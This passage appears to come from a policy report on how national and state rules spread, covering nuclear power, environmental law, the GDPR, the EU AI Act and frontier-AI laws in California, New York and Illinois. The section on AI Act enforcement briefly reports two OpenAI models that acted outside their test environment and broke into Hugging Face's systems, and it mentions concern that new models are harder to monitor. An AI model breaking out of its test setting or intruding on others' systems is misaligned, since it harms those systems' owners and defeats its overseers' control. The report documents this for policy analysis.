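This table shows that policy varies widely between countries. France gets two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and Germany has none, even though their national elites are about as well connected as any two can be. The countries share a border and belong to the European Union, and their officials meet constantly.

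Differences in energy interests explain part of this. France has little coal, oil or gas of its own, and Canary Media traces the country's reliance on reactors to a push for energy independence in the 1970s. South Korea also imports most of its fuel. The United States has plenty of gas and coal, so it could lose interest in new reactors. China needs much more electricity and wants less of it to come from coal.

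But interests do not explain everything. Germany closed its last reactors a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, even though scarce and expensive gas gave it more reason than usual to keep them. It had decided to leave nuclear power for domestic political reasons that went back decades, and it set the final dates after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. China paused approvals after the same accident, then carried on building. In South Korea, a national election had more effect on policy than any worldwide consensus. A president elected in 2017 promised to phase reactors out, and his successor brought them back. *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), from the industry's trade body, World Nuclear Association, attributes delays in the country's building programme to the earlier loss of political support.

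### What it costs to build a reactor

The five countries' costs have diverged as well. The two American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, together cost nearly $35 billion, including interest, and came into service about seven years late. In France, builders started Flamanville 3 in 2007 and planned to finish by 2012, but it first supplied the grid at the end of 2024. Its owner initially estimated the cost at €3.3 billion and later at €13.2 billion before interest.

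China's State Council approved eight more reactors on 31 July 2026, six of one domestic design and two of another, according to World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026). *China approves 4 new nuclear power projects* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, puts the total investment at more than 170 billion yuan ($25.2 billion), while China Economic Review's *China approves eight new nuclear reactors* (2026) gives 160 billion yuan. By either estimate, each reactor should cost about $3 billion, less than a fifth of the American figure. These are forecasts, and Chinese wages are lower, so the real gap may be smaller, though it is unlikely to disappear.

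Regulation is only one possible reason for the difference. China and South Korea build the same designs repeatedly, which keeps experienced workers and suppliers in business. A reactor that China connected to the grid in 2025 took 62 months to build, according to the World Nuclear Association. American and French builders had mostly stopped for a generation and had to relearn the work on unfamiliar designs. Strict rules may have contributed to that gap, but so did cheap gas in the United States and, in France, already having most of the reactors the country needed.

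### Did American rules slow everyone else down?

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* describes nuclear power as a technology that one country's rules held back worldwide. On this account, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its requirements until new plants were uneconomical. Its rules applied only in the United States, but countries that build reactors today still use designs developed before 1970. China's experimental molten salt reactor, for example, follows the design of one that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969.

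The argument depends on invention being much harder than copying. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, where skills, money and customers have gathered over many years. If regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually does not reappear in another country. Copying an existing machine is easier because the designs are available and everyone can see that it works. The country with the leading cluster could therefore slow the whole field by restraining itself, at least for a while.

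Global figures are partly consistent with this. Reactors' share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to 9% in 2025. But reactors produced more electricity in 2025 than ever before, and their share fell because other sources grew faster. The age of the designs is weak evidence too. The type of reactor may be old, but engineers have revised it many times, and utilities have good reasons to prefer a type with decades of operating experience. AI Impacts also cites a Chinese reactor based on a German one that ran from 1967 to 1988, but American regulators did not stop Germany from developing that design further.

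The clearest effect of Western restraint was a change in which countries build reactors. According to the International Energy Agency's annual *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), 94% of the reactors begun in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design. China is doing what Hanson expected some country to do. It took longer than he might have guessed, because a country needs money, engineers and a large electricity grid before it can build reactors in series. A similar delay with AI could be valuable, but China is already one of the two leading countries in AI and would not need decades to catch up.

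Nye's idea about first adopters fits the history of nuclear power better than Hanson's idea about elites. France and South Korea both began their large programmes with reactors based on technology from the United States, the first adopter, but did not copy its later reluctance to build.

Hanson allowed that nuclear power might be a special case, since the technology is so close to nuclear weapons that major powers could have put pressure on other countries. *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* supports his caution. Of the 66 reactors under construction at the start of 2026, 50 were in countries with nuclear weapons, and companies controlled by such countries were building another 13 elsewhere. The other three were in South Korea. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons also provides for international inspections, so governments have not left nuclear technology entirely to national rules.

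Opinion has recently shifted in many countries at once, as Hanson would predict. Belgium lifted its ban on new reactors in May 2025, and a plant in Michigan became the first in the United States to return to operating status after a shutdown that was meant to be permanent. According to the World Nuclear Association, 38 countries have endorsed a goal of tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. A shared worry about energy supplies could explain this shift as well as fashion could. But construction has not followed. Nine of the eleven reactors begun in 2025 were in China, and the other two were in Russia. Countries can express a consensus in speeches and targets long before they act on it, whether the consensus favors building or restraint.

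### Thirty years of environmental rules

Lockdowns and reactors are only two cases, and Hanson chose them because they seemed to fit. *Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008) covers 40 environmental policies, from limits on lead in petrol to targets for recycling glass, in 24 industrialised countries between 1970 and 2000. All the countries were European except the United States, Mexico and Japan.

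In 1970 the average policy existed in 11% of the countries. By 2000 it existed in 78%, and the limits had generally become stricter. Policies that no international law required also spread, from 11% of the countries to 70%, although the list of such policies changed as treaties came to cover some of them. For example, six countries in 1970 limited the copper, lead, zinc and chromium that factories release into rivers and lakes. By 2000, 23 countries did, including Hungary, which copied Germany's limits. These standards rose even though no international rule required them and they raised costs for domestic industry, so competition should have weakened them.

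To find out why, the researchers compared all 276 pairs of countries and looked for what predicted how much more alike each pair became in a decade. They tested three international causes: binding law, communication between governments, and competition. They measured binding law by shared membership of the EU and of other treaties. They measured communication by shared membership of 35 international organisations, giving more weight to those whose members interact often and on many subjects. They measured competition by trade and economic openness.

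Competition had no clear effect, and the relative importance of binding law and communication depends on the model. In the simplest model, a typical increase (one standard deviation) in shared treaty commitments was associated with about 5 extra percentage points of similarity per decade, and a typical increase in communication with about 1.7. When the researchers also accounted for trade, culture, wealth and other domestic factors, the figures were about 4 and 3.6. This may be why they name binding law as the main cause in their summary but call communication equally important in their conclusion.

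This is less encouraging for Grace than it sounds, because two governments that talked a lot were more likely to both limit a given pollutant, but no more likely to set the limit at the same level. Treaties and EU membership helped to spread the limits and also made their levels more alike. If AI rules spread the same way, officials who meet at summits might all require safety tests, but a company could still choose the country with the easiest test.

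Not every country joined in. The United States and Denmark each had 13 of the 40 policies in 1980. By 2000 Denmark had 39 and the United States had 17, the fewest of all. An average across 24 countries hides this gap, and a high average for AI rules would be little reassurance if the country left behind were the one with the leading AI companies.

Treaties may also partly explain why competition had a weak effect. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) extended the data to 2005 and found a race to the top in standards, but also that countries looked for common international rules when competition was imminent. If governments agree on binding rules wherever competition threatens to undercut them, the remaining national rules will look less vulnerable to competition than they would be without treaties. Holzinger and colleagues also studied only written policies, and suspected that some countries might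 adopt strict laws for their reputation and then compete by not enforcing them.

### When everyone copies the same mistake

Hanson objects to uniform rules because they leave too few experiments. If every country has the same policy, nobody can see what a different one would have done. In 2020 he complained that authorities everywhere had refused even small trials of alternatives. The alternatives included cheap, quick tests that were less reliable than laboratory ones, and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Governments were less rigid than he feared. Within about a year, researchers in Britain had infected volunteers in a study of the virus, and several countries were handing out quick tests in large numbers. But by then the first vaccines had gone through ordinary trials.

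One of his readers asked what would ever correct rules that are too strict. A catastrophe shows that a regulator allowed too much, but nobody sees the benefits of a banned technology. If blame works this way, countries that copy one another should drift towards excessive caution. Someone who fears AI might welcome that. At present, however, many governments are more afraid of being blamed for falling behind in AI than for allowing too much, and copying would spread that fear just as easily.

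Whether copying is good or bad depends on how many countries have to get the answer right. If ten governments each have a 90% chance of adopting a sensible rule and decide independently, at least one will almost certainly adopt it, but there is only a 35% chance that all ten will. If nine of them copy the tenth, there is a 90% chance that all ten adopt it and a 10% chance that none does. Copying is therefore better when a single careless country could endanger everyone, but independence is better when the aim is to discover a good policy, because one success is enough for the others to learn from.

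AI policy needs both uniformity and variety. Governments might all have to restrain the most dangerous research, but they could still disagree about how to recognise it. If several countries copied the same threshold for training compute, and developers found a way to build a dangerous model with a tenth of that compute, all of those countries would miss it. Countries that also tested models for dangerous abilities, or inspected laboratories, would have a chance of noticing. Varying the methods of detection does little harm, but letting one country go without restraint as an experiment could end with nobody left to learn from it.

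## Data protection and the EU AI Act: the pull of a large market

Rules can also spread because companies want customers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named this the Brussels effect, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the European Union can export its standards without using international institutions or asking other countries to cooperate. If she is right, Grace's "crop of local regulation" would not be needed everywhere, because one strict jurisdiction with enough customers could have much of the same effect.

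### When one market can set rules for others

Bradford thinks a market's rules spread abroad only under five conditions. The market must be large. Few global companies would give up the EU's roughly 450 million people. Its government must be able to regulate, with expert officials and heavy penalties. The government must also want strict rules, since a company that meets the strictest standard can usually sell everywhere else too. The target of the rules must be unable to leave. Consumers rarely move abroad to avoid a safety standard, but investors readily move money to avoid a tax. Finally, splitting a product by region must cost a company more than following the strict rule everywhere.

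The iPhone shows how much depends on that last condition. The EU required new phones to have USB-C charging sockets from the end of 2024, and Apple changed the socket worldwide in 2023, presumably because making two versions would have cost more than making one. When another EU law forced Apple to allow rival app shops in 2024, Apple allowed them in the EU but kept its old rules in the United States. Software costs little to split because it can check where a customer lives.

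Training a frontier model is so expensive that a company is unlikely to train a second one for Europe, but it can switch off a feature for European accounts at almost no cost. A European rule about how companies make their models should therefore spread further beyond Europe than one about what a chatbot shows its users. But laboratories and data centres can move, unlike customers, and most of the leading ones are already outside Europe.

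*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies outside the EU choose to follow its rules, from a de jure effect, in which other governments pass similar laws. The first can lead to the second. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan companies will follow the EU's AI rules to keep their European customers, then lobby their own government to impose the same rules on their competitors.

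If a company's home country has no similar law, the company will follow European rules only while the European market is worth the trouble. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues against treating such compliance as approval of European values, because the company may just be managing a risk.

### How privacy law spread

The standard example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data. People can ask to see their data and can require a company to correct it or, in many cases, delete it. Companies generally have 72 hours to report a data breach to the authorities. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in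 the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 120 countries with data privacy laws in early 2017 and 172 in early 2025. His standard is fairly basic, so the count includes many laws much weaker than the GDPR. Most of these countries had privacy laws before the GDPR applied, although many had borrowed from the EU's 1995 directive.

A treaty played some part in the spread of privacy laws. The Council of Europe opened a data protection convention in 1981, and countries outside Europe can join it. But it has only 55 parties, so more than a hundred countries passed privacy laws that it did not require. Parallel national rules have spread to more countries in data protection than in human cloning.

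One reason is that the EU rewards countries for copying its rules. Companies can send personal data freely from the EU to another country if the European Commission, the EU's executive, has decided that the country protects the data about as well as the EU does. Otherwise they usually need special contracts, which take lawyers' time and may not survive a court challenge. Japan set up an independent privacy regulator in 2016 and won approval in 2019. South Korea strengthened the independence of its regulator in 2020 and won approval the next year. Both governments risked missing out on easier data transfers if they didn't act, unlike governments that copy rules only out of respect for their peers.

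*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, objects to this pressure because people end up living under rules they had no say in. That is a fair criticism of how the rules spread, but the report accepts that they have spread. It cites a study that found governments outside Europe moving their privacy standards closer to Europe's to try to secure market access and political favour.

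The reward has not always produced the same protection, however. To win approval, Japan wrote supplementary rules that could require a Japanese company to protect data from the EU more strictly than data collected in Japan. The United States got its approval without passing a general federal privacy law. The EU's highest court struck down two transatlantic arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. Each time, the two sides negotiated a replacement, and the third arrangement took effect in 2023. A country that Europe can't easily do without may get the benefits of copying EU rules while copying few of them, and the United States is in at least as strong a position in AI.

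China's 2021 privacy law places many of the same duties on companies as the GDPR does, but the Chinese state still has broad access to personal data. Comparing only these duties would overstate how similarly the two systems treat people.

### What companies did outside Europe

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says that global companies chose to follow the GDPR worldwide instead of running separate systems. Some did, including Microsoft, which announced in May 2018 that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its customers everywhere. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR applied until six months after. Websites, including those the GDPR did not bind, cut back their connections to outside technology providers such as advertising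 and analytics companies.

Other companies treat users differently depending on where they live. In April 2018 Facebook confirmed it would move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Australia from its Irish subsidiary's terms to American ones, which put them outside the GDPR's reach. The *Los Angeles Times* and many other American newspapers blocked European readers. In *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter examined the privacy policies of American online services and found that many treated Europeans and Americans differently.

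The GDPR changed some conduct abroad, but the claim that companies generally applied it worldwide is too strong. Facebook earned its money from advertising that used personal data, so it had more to gain from applying different rules inside and outside Europe than a company that sold office software did. If the same logic holds for AI, companies will apply European rules everywhere when the rules cost little to follow, and try to limit them to Europe when they forbid something profitable.

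### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, reaches foreign companies in much the same way. The Commission's guidelines class a model as general-purpose AI if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, according to a statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act requires the provider of such a model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

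The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. Loss of control is close to the danger that Grace expected every rational government to worry about, and here it appears in binding law. But the Act does not forbid anyone to train a model above the threshold, and a company that manages the risks well enough can keep building larger ones.

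The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider, and the chapter on safety and security is for the few with the most advanced models.

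Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI among those that signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code restricts innovation. No Chinese developer is on the list.

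Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that companies that signed the code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. Meta later joined a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, whose terms it liked better.

### Enforcement and delay

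The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The current timetable follows.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; rules on disclosing AI to users |
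| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices |

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. In June the Council of the EU announced final approval of the delay, as part of a wider effort to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Yet the same law added the ban on sexual images and did not postpone the duties for the most advanced models. Those duties are the part of the Act that matters most for dangerous AI research, while the delayed rules affect many more businesses.

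Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, examine models, order corrections and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also have a model taken off the European market. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk.

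*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

These are early steps, and the AI Office has few people for the job. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. An open letter that Uuk describes points out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to learn to check figures such as training compute.

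An incident in July showed how much the EU depends on AI companies for information. Two OpenAI models, acting outside their test environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

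Political pressure may also weaken enforcement. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", Soares writes. Bradford's theory requires a government willing to use its market power, and using it against American AI companies has become riskier for the EU.

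### Has the AI Act spread?

Canada and Brazil came closest to the EU's design. Both drafted bills that, like the Act, regulate particular uses of AI as well as the technology itself, according to *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025). Canada's bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament, and the next government's AI minister said he would put less emphasis on regulation. Brazil's Senate passed its bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, also sets stricter duties for high-impact uses. Britain chose a "pro-innovation approach" with no binding requirements.

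Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded in 2022 that parts of the Act would spread in both ways. They thought worldwide compliance was most likely for high-risk systems sold by large American technology firms. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so nobody can properly test the prediction until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Also in 2022, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected a more limited effect. He argued that software for tasks such as hiring is often built around local customers and data, so a company could follow the European rules only in Europe.

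Governments also gain less from copying the AI Act than from copying the GDPR. A country with a privacy law like the GDPR can win free movement of data, but a country with a law like the AI Act gets no comparable privilege for its developers, whose models still have to meet the European rules. The remaining reasons to copy the Act are reputation, lobbying by exporters and the convenience of a ready-made text, though that text may not suit the country that borrows it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes the Act as gaining influence in the same way as the GDPR, but also reports critics' worry that poorer countries have different economies and less capacity to enforce such rules. A government that copies the Act without hiring staff to enforce it would add to the many rules that Schwab and colleagues found to "diverge on force".

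The code of practice is better evidence of a Brussels effect on frontier AI. If European law requires OpenAI to test whether a model can help make biological weapons, the results are just as informative about the same model in Texas, so the company has little reason to test only the European version. In July 2026 OpenAI set out how its safety work corresponds to the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

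It is less clear how much the code changed what companies do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before it existed, and its drafters drew on such frameworks, so some of the practices that the EU appears to have prompted probably began with the companies. The law may still make it harder for a company to abandon its promises when a competitor gets ahead.

### Late and altered products

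Companies have often released AI products later in the EU than in the United States.

| Product | United States | European Union | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | About 4 months |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | October 2024 | March 2025 | About 5 months |
| Muse, Meta's personal agent | September 2026 | December 2026 | About 3 months |

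Most of these delays had little to do with the AI Act. Google postponed Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. Apple blamed its delay on the EU's competition rules for large platforms. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest case, Muse, reached the EU on 7 December, two weeks after its British launch. Meta's refusal to sign the code therefore did not keep Muse out of the EU market, though Meta still has to comply with the Act.

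Some AI products came to the EU in a different form. When Meta AI first launched there, it could only chat in text, and Meta said it had not trained the model on European users' data. In 2024 the social network X agreed to stop using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, after the Irish regulator took it to court. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.2 model, but its licence did not give individuals living in the EU or companies based there the right to use the versions that could interpret images.

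These cases show that companies can split AI products by region when they want to. They also show that withholding a product has a limited effect. Customers in Europe had to wait for Meta's model, but the research continued because Meta had already built the model and could go on improving it with everyone else's data.

### Research that never reaches the European market

Control over access to European customers gives the EU the most leverage over models that companies plan to sell there, but even then the leverage may come late. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. A test just before the model's European launch would have come only after those six months of internal use.

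The code partly recognises this problem. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and a company would mostly use that ability internally. But the Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers disagree about how far these exemptions protect a company that uses its best model only to build the next one.

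A company can also deny that European law applies to it. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what it did with personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not cover it. The regulator then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, which could restrict the app in Italy but did not affect what DeepSeek trained in China.

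Even a company with many European customers will leave the EU if staying costs too much. Suppose it earns $40 billion a year, a quarter of it in the EU. The largest fine for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models would be $1.2 billion, and a complete ban would cost it $10 billion a year in sales. It would spend $50 million on safety tests to avoid either. But if the EU told it to stop research that the company expected to bring in $100 billion a year, it would make more money by leaving. The pull of the EU market can therefore spread precautions, but probably not a ban on the most valuable research.

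However, AI companies need revenue to pay for their computing power, and a company that gave up Europe might fall behind a competitor that stayed. The threat would be stronger if other large markets made it at the same time. Losing the EU, Japan, Britain and India together would hurt a company far more than losing any one of them, so similar rules are useful even in countries that have no frontier developers.

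The threat of exclusion from the European market puts less pressure on governments than on companies. In Grace's game, a state that sees a low risk of disaster holds back only if an outside penalty outweighs its gain from building. A state that wanted a military advantage could pay for the research itself, and a secret government laboratory has no European customers to lose. The AI Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

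## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Most of the companies that build frontier models are American. Congress has passed no law on how they should build them, but three states have. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a rewritten version in March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The laws share most of their definitions almost word for word, though no state had to agree with the others.

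### What the laws require

All three laws apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take over 3,000 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months. Later training also counts toward the total, so a company that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and refines it with another 3 × 10^25 has exceeded the threshold.

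The heaviest duties apply to large developers, which together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

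Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties than large ones, but both must publish a report on each new model when they release it and tell a state office about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
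| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Largest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
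| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |

Published accounts differ on some of these dates. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates the Illinois signing to 7 July, but Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) covered the ceremony on 6 July. New York has two dates because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on the understanding that legislators would change it.

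None of the three laws limits how powerful a model can be or requires a company to ask permission before training one. New York and Illinois do forbid a large developer to develop a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the company only has to pay a fee and give its names, addresses, main owners and contacts.

### From company policy to state law

The safety frameworks began as voluntary company policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed within a year. Each company described abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and explained what safeguards it would add if a model acquired them. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover. Most are familiar from those earlier policies, including the thresholds for recognising dangerous abilities, the safeguards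 that apply once a model reaches them, and the security of unreleased models.

California's legislators acknowledged that SB 53 drew on what companies were already doing. One of the findings at the start of the law is that the major developers "have already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but that not all developers report enough, or consistently enough. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this finding almost unchanged.

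Turning company policy into law meant that legislators didn't have to invent safety procedures for a technology few of them understood, and companies could hardly complain that their own procedures were unworkable. But each company still decides what counts as too dangerous. It can also be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less or make vaguer promises.

The compute threshold came from the federal government. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI told companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A California bill, SB 1047, used the same number, along with a training cost of over $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the three state laws kept its threshold, including the wording.

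### New York rewrites its law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The bill was closer to SB 1047, with a similar compute and cost threshold and ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Hochul wanted a weaker law. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she opened negotiations with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, which California had changed significantly at the request of AI developers. Legislators then negotiated some stronger terms back in.

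Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions.

| | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No rule |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
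| Deaths or serious injuries in the definition of harm | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Report on each new model | Not required | Required |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Not required | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Most, but not all, of the important changes weakened the law. The amended act covers smaller disasters, requires companies to disclose more, and creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can write further rules, which California's agency cannot do.

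SB 53 had not yet taken effect when Hochul proposed using its wording, so she could not have chosen it for its results. In that respect she was emulating California rather than learning from its experience. But the copying had a practical purpose that emulation often lacks, because companies would find two matching laws easier to follow than two different ones, whether or not the shared text was the best available.

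### What Illinois added

When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its 72-hour deadline, penalties and disclosure statement from New York, and its whistleblower protection from California. California requires a framework to describe how a company "approaches" the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. Illinois returned to California's word, "approaches".

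The study of public AI registers found that similar texts alone don't prove borrowing, but here there is also evidence of contact. OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in the Illinois debate. Secure AI, an advocacy group, helped shape the Illinois bill and is apparently the same organisation as the Secure AI Project, which the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists among the sponsors of SB 53. The three laws are therefore close to a single decision, rather than three independent judgements that the danger is real.

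The main addition in Illinois is a yearly audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it complies with the act's rules on frameworks and reports. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require that they be read on its premises and may forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

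TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection has some merit. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers often lack experience of formal audits. Legislators had already amended the bill to delay the start from 2027 to 2028 and clarify who could be an auditor. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* links these amendments to concerns from Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency.

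Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, pointed out that the auditor checks whether a company did what its framework promised, so a company could pass the audit and still release something dangerous. He told Dougherty that outside experts should eventually judge the risks and whether a model is ready for release.

### Did matching lower the standard?

New York's final law was weaker than the bill that the legislature had passed. The state dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, which was the only rule in this episode that could have stopped a company from doing something profitable. European biologists had similarly treated the American guidelines on recombinant DNA as an upper limit on strictness. Once a respected jurisdiction has a moderate rule, officials elsewhere can present anything stricter as an obstacle to uniformity.

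Hochul could have vetoed the original bill, though, so it may be the wrong comparison for the weaker law she was willing to sign. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California went a year without any law on frontier models.

All three legislatures considered yearly audits, but only Illinois added them. New York removed them from its act, and California's SB 53 was enacted without them. LegiPlex's *Artificial intelligence models*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, still describes audits in SB 53, apparently from an earlier version. Because the states shared a template, Illinois could add an audit without changing the rest, and legislators and companies only had to debate the new requirement.

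In practice, a company that operates in all three states also tends to have to meet the strictest version of each duty. From January 2027, it will have to report an incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, so California's 15-day deadline will give it little extra time. If it hid the incident from all three states, its penalties for a first violation could add up to $3 million. This is still very little for such a company, since California's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it.

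### Why developers wanted the laws to match

Developers had said for years that they wanted a single federal law. When Congress didn't pass one, some settled for similar state laws. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that the federal government was still best placed to lead, but that the three states could help create "a de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously and received only five votes against it in the Senate.

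The bill meant little extra work for the developers that supported it. Latham & Watkins told developers that if they were already prepared for California and New York, they would need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits began. Each additional law with the same text adds another office to notify but hardly any new safety work, whereas a law with different definitions might require separate tests and documents.

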